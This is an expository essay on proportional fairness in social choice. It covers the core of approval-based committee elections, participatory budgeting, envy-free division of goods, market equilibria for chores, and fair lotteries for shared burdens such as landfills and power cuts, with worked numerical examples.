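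In the election with 18 seats, a seat costs 1/6. If Thiele's rule elects the ten shared candidates and neither private one, voters 1 and 2 together can pay at most 10/6 of their 2 units. They keep at least 1/3, so one of them has at least 1/6 left, enough to buy a seat for their private candidate. If the two private candidates instead replace two of voter 3's, voters 1 and 2 can each pay 1/12 to each of their 11 winners and keep 1/12, so each shared candidate receives exactly 1/6. Voter 3 can pay 1/7 to each of six winners and keep 1/7, which is just too little to buy another seat. These payments prove that this committee is in the core.

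To find such a committee in general, Becker and colleagues score each committee by how evenly its supporters can divide their money without overpaying any winner, a measure they call *harmonic entropy*. When every voter divides their money equally, the score equals Thiele's. If the supporters of some losing candidate held n/k in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the score by at least n/k. Removing some member of the enlarged committee would then lower the score by at most n/(k + 1), so the swap would raise the score overall. The highest-scoring committee allows no such swap and is therefore in the core.

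Finding the highest-scoring committee is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. But the argument works for any committee that no single swap can improve by much. A computer can find one in polynomial time by starting with any committee and swapping members until no swap improves the score by much. A computer has also checked the existence proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

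The authors credit GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, with finding the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. They first asked for an approximation to the core. The model reached a factor of about 2.065 and, after repeated prompts, the exact result. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* had posed the problem as a challenge to find an election with an empty core, but the theorem shows that none exists. Peters told Epoch AI that the team would probably not have found the proof without the model, but that a simple prompt doesn't seem to be enough for it to solve the problem.

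### Unequal costs and richer preferences

*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) soon extended the harmonic entropy method to projects with different costs. Each voter gives every project a utility between 0 and 1, and the method subtracts a penalty for spending from the score of a set of projects. The resulting set fits the budget, and no group can use its share of the money to raise every member's utility by 1 or more.

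With approval ballots, utilities are whole numbers, so any gain is at least 1 and Skowron's guarantee is the exact core, even when one project costs a hundred times as much as another. With fractional utilities, the allowance is unavoidable. In the two towns with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, every committee faces an objection, but each member of the objecting group gains only 0.5.

When voters may rank whole outcomes in any way, Song and Nguyen's ordinal Lindahl equilibrium gives the factor of 6.24 described earlier, but their proof doesn't provide an efficient way to compute such an outcome in general. They can compute an outcome with a factor of 11.6 if the list of possible objections isn't too long. To do this, they draw voters' incomes from a uniform distribution, which turns the equilibrium conditions into linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly.

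### Goods that people divide among themselves

Maximising the product of utilities works better for dividing indivisible items that each person uses alone than it does for choosing shared projects. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2019 that an allocation with the largest product is Pareto optimal and *envy-free up to one good*, meaning that if one person prefers another's share to their own, removing a single item from that share would end the envy.

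Suppose two sisters inherit a painting, a clock and a rug, which each of them values at 5, 4 and 3. The product of the sisters' total values is largest when one gets the painting and the other gets the clock and the rug, which gives 5 × 7 = 35. The sister with the painting envies the other, but would not if we ignored the clock.

The proof starts with an allocation x that gives everyone positive utility and has the largest product. Suppose person j holds a good g, and we give it to person i. This adds u_i(g) to i's utility and takes u_j(g) from j's. The product can't rise, which simplifies to

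u_i(g)/(u_i(x) + u_i(g)) ≤ u_j(g)/u_j(x).

The right-hand side is the fraction of j's utility that comes from g, so it adds up to 1 over all of j's goods, and the left-hand sides add up to at most 1. If h is the most that i values any one of these goods, each denominator on the left is at most u_i(x) + h, so i values j's whole share at no more than u_i(x) + h. Therefore i would not envy j if the good i values most were removed from j's share.

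Adding up the same inequality over all the goods in any other allocation y gives a version of proportional fairness:

(1/n) Σ_i u_i(y)/(u_i(x) + h_i) ≤ 1,

where h_i is the value to person i of the best single good they receive under y. In other words, the percentage test holds if we first add one good to everyone's current utility. The exact test can fail. In the sisters' case, giving everything to the one with the painting would multiply her utility by 12/5 and reduce the other's to zero, an average ratio of 1.2. With the allowance, her ratio is 12/(5 + 5), and the average is 0.6. If the sisters toss a coin for the two shares, each expects 6 and the exact test holds.

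The allowance isn't enough for shared decisions. In Fain and colleagues' example with ten yes-or-no issues, abandoning the combination with the largest product would raise half of the voters from a utility of 1 to 10 and leave the rest with nothing. Even after adding the value of one issue to everyone's current utility, the ratio of new to current utility is 10/2 = 5 for the half who gain, and the average across all voters is 2.5. When a private good changes hands, only one person loses and one gains, so maximising the product balances their claims. Changing one of the issues would help ten voters but leave another with zero, and maximising the product rules out any change that does that.

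## Does proportional fairness work for sharing out burdens?

A county has to put a landfill somewhere, and a power company short of electricity has to decide which districts lose power. Cookson and colleagues study decisions like these, where the group still chooses a lottery over alternatives, but every alternative has a positive cost for at least one voter. Each voter i has a cost c_i(a) ≥ 0 for each alternative a, and the voter's cost for a lottery x, written c_i(x), is the average of these costs weighted by the lottery's shares.

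We could treat costs as negative utilities. The minus signs cancel in the ratio u_i(y)/u_i(x), which becomes c_i(y)/c_i(x), but a ratio above 1 now means that the voter is worse off. The test therefore turns around. A lottery x is proportionally fair for costs if

(1/n) Σ_i c_i(y)/c_i(x) ≥ 1

for every lottery y, so no switch may bring the average cost ratio below 1. As before, it is enough to check single alternatives, and every alternative in use must score exactly 1.

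Suppose that one of three districts must be without power at any time, at a cost of 1 to that district. If the cuts rotate equally, each district has a cost of 1/3. Moving all the cuts to one district would give ratios of new cost to old of 3, 0 and 0, which average 1, so the rotation passes. But cutting off district 1 all the time passes too. Districts 2 and 3 then have no cost, so moving any of the cuts to them would give an infinite ratio, which now counts in the lottery's favour. The convention that ruled out every lottery leaving somebody with nothing when sharing benefits therefore favours lotteries that spare somebody entirely when sharing burdens.

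Alternating between any two districts is also proportionally fair, for a total of seven proportionally fair lotteries. Cookson and colleagues prove that with m alternatives, such lotteries produce at most 2^m − 1 different lists of costs, and this example reaches that limit.

### Wages for chores

Economists had already developed a market theory for dividing chores. Each chore carries a wage, everybody has to earn the same total, and each person earns it in the way they find least burdensome. Wages and a division of the chores form an equilibrium if all the chores get done this way.

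*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two people and three chores, say cooking, cleaning and shopping. The chores have disutilities of 1, 3 and 1 for the first person, and 2, 1 and 1 for the second. If each person has to earn 1, there are four equilibria.

| Wages for cooking, cleaning, shopping | Person 1 does | Cost to person 1 | Cost to person 2 | Product of costs |
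|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/2 | Cooking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | Cooking, half the shopping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1/2, 1, 1/2 | Cooking, shopping | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | Cooking, shopping, 1/6 of the cleaning | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

When cleaning pays well, person 2 can earn enough from cleaning alone, and person 1 has to do all the shopping. When the wages are equal, they share the shopping. The market gives no reason to prefer one set of wages over another, but the choice affects how well off each person is. In the first row, person 2 is no better off than if they did half of every chore, and in the last row the same is true of person 1.

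Neither maximising nor minimising the product of the costs gives a good division. The product is largest when person 1 cleans and person 2 cooks and shops. Each then has a cost of 3, twice as much as in the second row, because each is doing the work they mind most. The product is smallest, at zero, when one person does everything.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues found that the equilibria are instead exactly the divisions where everybody has a positive cost and the product of costs has a *critical point* on the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto optimal divisions). At a critical point, if we measure each person's costs in units that make their present cost 1, no division has a lower total cost, which is the percentage test again. A critical point can be a peak of the product along the frontier, as in the second row, or a trough, as in the third.

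Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the largest product on the frontier, but give no specific argument that it is fair. With any such choice, the selected equilibrium can jump as people's views of how burdensome the chores are change gradually. There can be 31 equilibria with only six people and five chores. The problem also arises outside markets. With at least four people and two chores, no rule that always picks a single result can be continuous and efficient while also ensuring that nobody prefers somebody else's chores. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, conclude that a more practical rule for chores is to give everyone the same fraction of the burden they would bear by doing all the work, which is a third in the example.

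Reducing the total work can leave someone worse off if the division must be efficient and nobody may bear more than half of their burden from doing all the work. Suppose chore a is a burden of 1 for person 1 and 4 for person 2, while chore b is a burden of 4 for person 1 and 1 for person 2. Any efficient division gives somebody, say person 1, a burden of at most 1. Now suppose eight-ninths of chore a disappears. Doing everything that remains would be a burden of 4/9 + 1 = 13/9 for person 2, who can therefore be given at most 13/18 of b. Person 1 has to do at least the other 5/18, which is a burden of 10/9, more than before. With goods, this never happens under the Nash rule when utilities are share-weighted sums, since an extra good leaves everyone at least as well off.

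Sharing out chores differs from sharing out goods, even though doing 30% of a chore is the same as being excused from 70% of it, and being excused is a good. Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that for n people there are n − 1 units of exemption from each chore, and nobody can use more than one. An ordinary market for goods has no such cap on what each person can consume.

The equilibria are also harder to compute. *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026) and *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) both prove that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class CLS. These problems always have a solution, which a step-by-step search will eventually reach, but nobody knows a method that is always fast. Kroer and colleagues found a fast method for cases where how burdensome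 a chore is to someone depends on only two characteristics, such as how long it takes and how dirty it is, which people may weigh differently.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find, but not by the obvious method of repeatedly lowering the sum of the logarithms of the costs. That method can drift towards a division in which somebody does nothing, where the sum falls without limit. Chaudhury and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by searching over wages instead of divisions. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, extended the idea to a wider class of cost functions.

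### A group's share of a landfill

If two people share a single chore that costs each of them 1, the only equilibrium splits it equally. But giving the whole chore to one of them also passes the percentage test, for the same reason that cutting off one district does. Cookson and colleagues show that for chores, the equilibria are exactly the proportionally fair divisions in which everybody bears some cost. They then ask whether this condition is also a good standard for landfills and power cuts, which requires a version of the core.

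The core counts only what a group could achieve with its own share, which is a cautious assumption for benefits but the most generous one possible for costs. If voters could scale the cost of a proposal down to 1/n of its original size, any voter who bore a cost under a lottery could object to it by proposing the same lottery again.

For chores, the problem can be solved by requiring a group that objects to do all the chores itself. A group S of the n people has a complaint if |S|/n times the cost each member would then bear is less than the cost that member bears now. A group of residents can't take on a whole landfill like this, because the site closest to them may also be close to other people.

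Cookson and colleagues offer two replacements. The *bounded-externality core* limits what a group's proposal may do to outsiders. A group S can object to a lottery x if there are a lottery y and a number α ≥ 0 such that

- c_i(y) ≤ α·c_i(x) for every voter i outside S;
- c_i(y) ≤ β·c_i(x) for every voter i in S, where β = (n − (n − |S|)·α)/|S|;

with a strict inequality for at least one voter. The formula for β makes the factors α and β average to 1 over all n voters. If the proposal spares outsiders completely, α is 0 and β is n/|S|, which is the test for chores. If α is 1, so is β, and the objection is simply that the lottery isn't Pareto optimal. Every proportionally fair lottery with positive costs is in this core, because an objection would make the cost ratios for the move to y add up to less than n.

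The *completion core* keeps the idea that a group controls its share of the probability, but assumes the worst about the rest. A group S can object to x if there is a lottery y such that

(|S|/n)·c_i(y) + ((n − |S|)/n)·max_a c_i(a) ≤ c_i(x)

for every member i, again with at least one strict inequality. Each member supposes that the outsiders will put their share on whichever alternative that member likes least. Applied to a single voter, this gives the individual fair share, so every voter gets at least 1/n of the way from their worst outcome to their best.

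The two definitions can disagree completely. Suppose two voters must choose between two sites.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to voter 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cost to voter 2 | 0 | 1 |

The only lottery in the bounded-externality core always picks site B, which is the best outcome for voter 1 and the worst for voter 2. If site A has a positive share p, voter 1 has a cost of (1 + p)/2 and can object by proposing site A outright. That would cost voter 2 nothing and voter 1 only 1, which is less than the permitted 2 × (1 + p)/2 = 1 + p. Voter 1 doesn't want site A, but the objection works because every lottery costs voter 1 at least 1/2, and the definition treats this unavoidable cost as if voter 1 were carrying half of the group's burden.

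The completion core contains only the even lottery, which seems to me the better answer because it gets both voters halfway from their worst outcome to their best.

### Prices for public burdens

A Lindahl equilibrium for burdens gives each voter personal prices and requires them to accept burdens worth at least 1/n at those prices. No voter can meet this requirement with a lottery they find less burdensome than the chosen one. The voters' prices for each alternative add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 if the chosen lottery gives that alternative positive probability.

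Tao and Zheng proposed this definition in 2025, but it allows waste. Suppose voter 1's costs for three alternatives are 0, 0 and 1, and voter 2's are 3, 4 and 4. The first alternative is clearly the best. Yet choosing the second is an equilibrium if voter 1's prices are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and voter 2's are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Voter 2 minimises cost by accepting the second alternative, and voter 1 has a cost of 0 under either of the first two, so has no reason to prefer the first.

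Cookson and colleagues add the condition that a voter with no cost must not be able to meet the requirement with less than one full unit of alternatives. This rules out the wasteful equilibrium in the example, where voter 1 could meet the requirement with two-thirds of a unit of the first alternative. With this change, they prove that a lottery is an equilibrium exactly when it is proportionally fair for costs. A voter with a positive cost faces a price of c_i(a)/(n·c_i(x)) for alternative a, so the prices for a add up to its score. Everybody bears some cost in exactly those equilibria where nobody earns credit for accepting an alternative that costs them nothing.

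The result about critical points also carries over, with a correction. Suppose one alternative costs the two voters 1 and 2, and another costs them 0 and 3. The first is Pareto optimal and is a critical point of the product among the possible costs, but it fails the percentage test, because switching to the second would give an average ratio of (0 + 3/2)/2 = 3/4. The theorem for chores holds if the set of possible costs also includes everything worse than what is possible, and if the product leaves out voters whose cost is zero. The paper credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking with finding both the counterexample and the need to enlarge the set.

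In the same example, the only proportionally fair lottery always chooses the second alternative, so voter 1 bears no cost. No lottery that gives both voters a positive cost passes the test. The bounded-externality core is also empty.

### When every voter can be singled out

These failures don't occur if, for each voter, there is an alternative that burdens only that voter. Cookson and colleagues call such problems *axes-cutting*, a term from Mariotti and Villar's *The Nash rationing problem* (2005). Chores have this property because one person can do all of them, and so do power cuts that affect one district at a time.

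In axes-cutting problems, a proportionally fair lottery with positive costs always exists, and one such lottery has the largest product of costs on the Pareto frontier. Under a proportionally fair lottery x, nobody bears more than 1/n of their largest possible cost. This follows from the percentage test, because the alternative a that burdens only voter i has a score of c_i(a)/(n·c_i(x)), which must be at least 1. These lotteries are also in both versions of the core. Cookson and colleagues adapt the method of Chaudhury and colleagues to find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

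Proportional fairness can put most of a burden where it harms the most people. Suppose two voters live near site A and one lives near site B, and a landfill costs 1 to each voter who lives near it and nothing to the others. The only proportionally fair split in which every voter bears some cost puts 2/3 of the waste at site A. If 99 voters lived near A and one near B, site A would get 99% of the waste, and the total cost would be about 98. Swapping the shares would reduce it to about 2.

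This strange result follows from the prices. Every voter must accept burdens worth 1/n, and voters who live near A can do so only at A, so the more of them there are, the more of the landfill has to go there. This makes sense for chores, because each person has less to do when more people work, but one person's exposure to a landfill doesn't reduce anyone else's.

Voters near site A would therefore do better if some of their neighbours did not take part. With one voter near each site, the split is 50–50, and a second voter near A raises that site's share to 2/3. Always using A and always using B also pass the percentage test, but the sensible lottery, with 1/3 at A, does not. Always using B instead would reduce two voters' costs to zero and raise the third's by 50%, so the average ratio of new to old cost would be 1/2.

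### Which axioms cause the trouble?

Mariotti and Villar tried to adapt Nash's axioms from sharing gains to sharing losses. They found that no rule that always selects a single outcome satisfies the obvious reformulation of these axioms. A suitable extension of them leads to a rule that can select several outcomes, namely the proportionally fair ones with positive costs.

Cookson and colleagues trace the unfairness to two of the axioms. Symmetry requires a rule to give every alternative the same share if each alternative costs a different voter 1 and everyone else nothing. The other, which they call *lower contraction consistency*, roughly requires that if a rule selects certain costs from a set of possibilities, it also selects them from any subset that contains them. They prove that no rule satisfying both axioms can always give every voter their individual fair share.

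The proof for three districts starts with equal rotation, which costs each district 1/3. Now suppose the company can only choose between cutting off district 1 completely and reducing the voltage everywhere, at a cost of 1/3 to each district. Reducing the voltage has the same costs as the rotation, so a rule that satisfies both axioms must choose it. But it is the worst outcome for districts 2 and 3, and fair share limits the cost to each of them to 2/9.

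This example doesn't persuade me that the axiom is at fault. If the districts' costs are comparable, lowering the voltage everywhere looks like the fair decision, whereas individual fair share would require the company to cut off district 1 at least a third of the time. The landfill example is a stronger case against the axioms. Cookson and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy symmetry and lower contraction consistency, ignore the units a voter uses, and guarantee that voters never lose by taking part.

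### Turning costs into benefits

The simplest alternative is to stop working with costs. The *Flipped-MNW* rule, named after maximum Nash welfare, gives each voter a utility for an alternative equal to the cost they avoid compared with their worst one:

v_i(a) = max_b c_i(b) − c_i(a).

It then applies the Nash rule to these utilities. In the example with two voters near site A and one near site B, this puts 1/3 of the waste at A and 2/3 at B. The lottery is in the completion core for any costs, because substituting the formula for v_i into the ordinary core condition gives the completion core condition. Voters also never lose by taking part, as with the Nash rule for benefits.

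However, the rule gives each voter zero utility for their worst alternative, so a proposal that nobody wants can change the result, as the fourth use of the shared room did. If someone proposes a third landfill site that would cost all three voters 2, the rule puts all the waste at B. Adding this site doesn't change the proportionally fair lotteries for costs.

The Nash rule also gives a harsh answer to the power-cut problem. District 1 could avoid a burden of up to 2/3, and districts 2 and 3 at most 1/3 each, but the rule doesn't take this difference in scale into account. Because two districts prefer one outcome and one prefers the other, it cuts off district 1 two-thirds of the time. District 1's burden is then 7/9, while districts 2 and 3 each have a burden of 1/9.

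When dividing chores, Flipped-MNW can leave someone with a higher cost than they would bear by doing an equal share of every chore. In one example from Cookson and colleagues, the first of two chores costs three people 1, 1 and 6, and the second costs them 5, 6 and 6. Flipped-MNW gives 90% of the second chore to person 3, at a cost of 5.4, although doing a third of both chores would cost them only 4. Market equilibria for chores never leave anyone worse off than an equal share would.

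### Which parts of the equivalence depend on the sign?

The percentage test and personal prices are linked in the same way for costs as for benefits. The proof also works with the inequalities reversed, apart from the extra condition for voters with no cost.

The link with the product depends on whether the lottery shares out benefits or costs. For benefits, a lottery that passes the test has the largest product, because the average of the ratios is at most 1 and their geometric mean can't exceed their average. For costs, the test requires the average to be at least 1, but the geometric mean can still be below 1. In the example with cooking, cleaning and shopping, moving from costs of 1.5 each to costs of 2 and 1 gives ratios of 4/3 and 2/3. Their average is 1, but the product of costs falls from 2.25 to 2.

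If no alternative has a smaller product of costs than x, the cost ratios for a move from x to any alternative have a geometric mean of at least 1. Their average is at least as large as their geometric mean, so it is also at least 1. Cookson and colleagues use this to show that some single alternative is always proportionally fair for costs. They take the alternatives that give the most voters zero cost, then choose the one with the smallest product of costs for the remaining voters. The outcome can still be very lopsided, such as leaving one district permanently in the dark.

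When people share burdens, the equilibrium may not be unique because of the shape of the frontier. For two people who share benefits, the frontier bulges away from the origin and the curves of constant product bulge towards it, so the highest curve that reaches the frontier touches it at only one pair of utilities. When they share burdens, the relevant frontier is the side nearest the origin, which bends the same way as the curves. Curves can touch it at several points, each of which is a different equilibrium.

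The proof that proportionally fair lotteries are in the core also relies on outcomes being benefits rather than costs. With benefits, the objecting group's own ratios are enough to push the average above 1. With costs, an objection has to bring the average below 1, so the outsiders' ratios count too, and a group can't make a valid objection without limiting the harm it does to outsiders.
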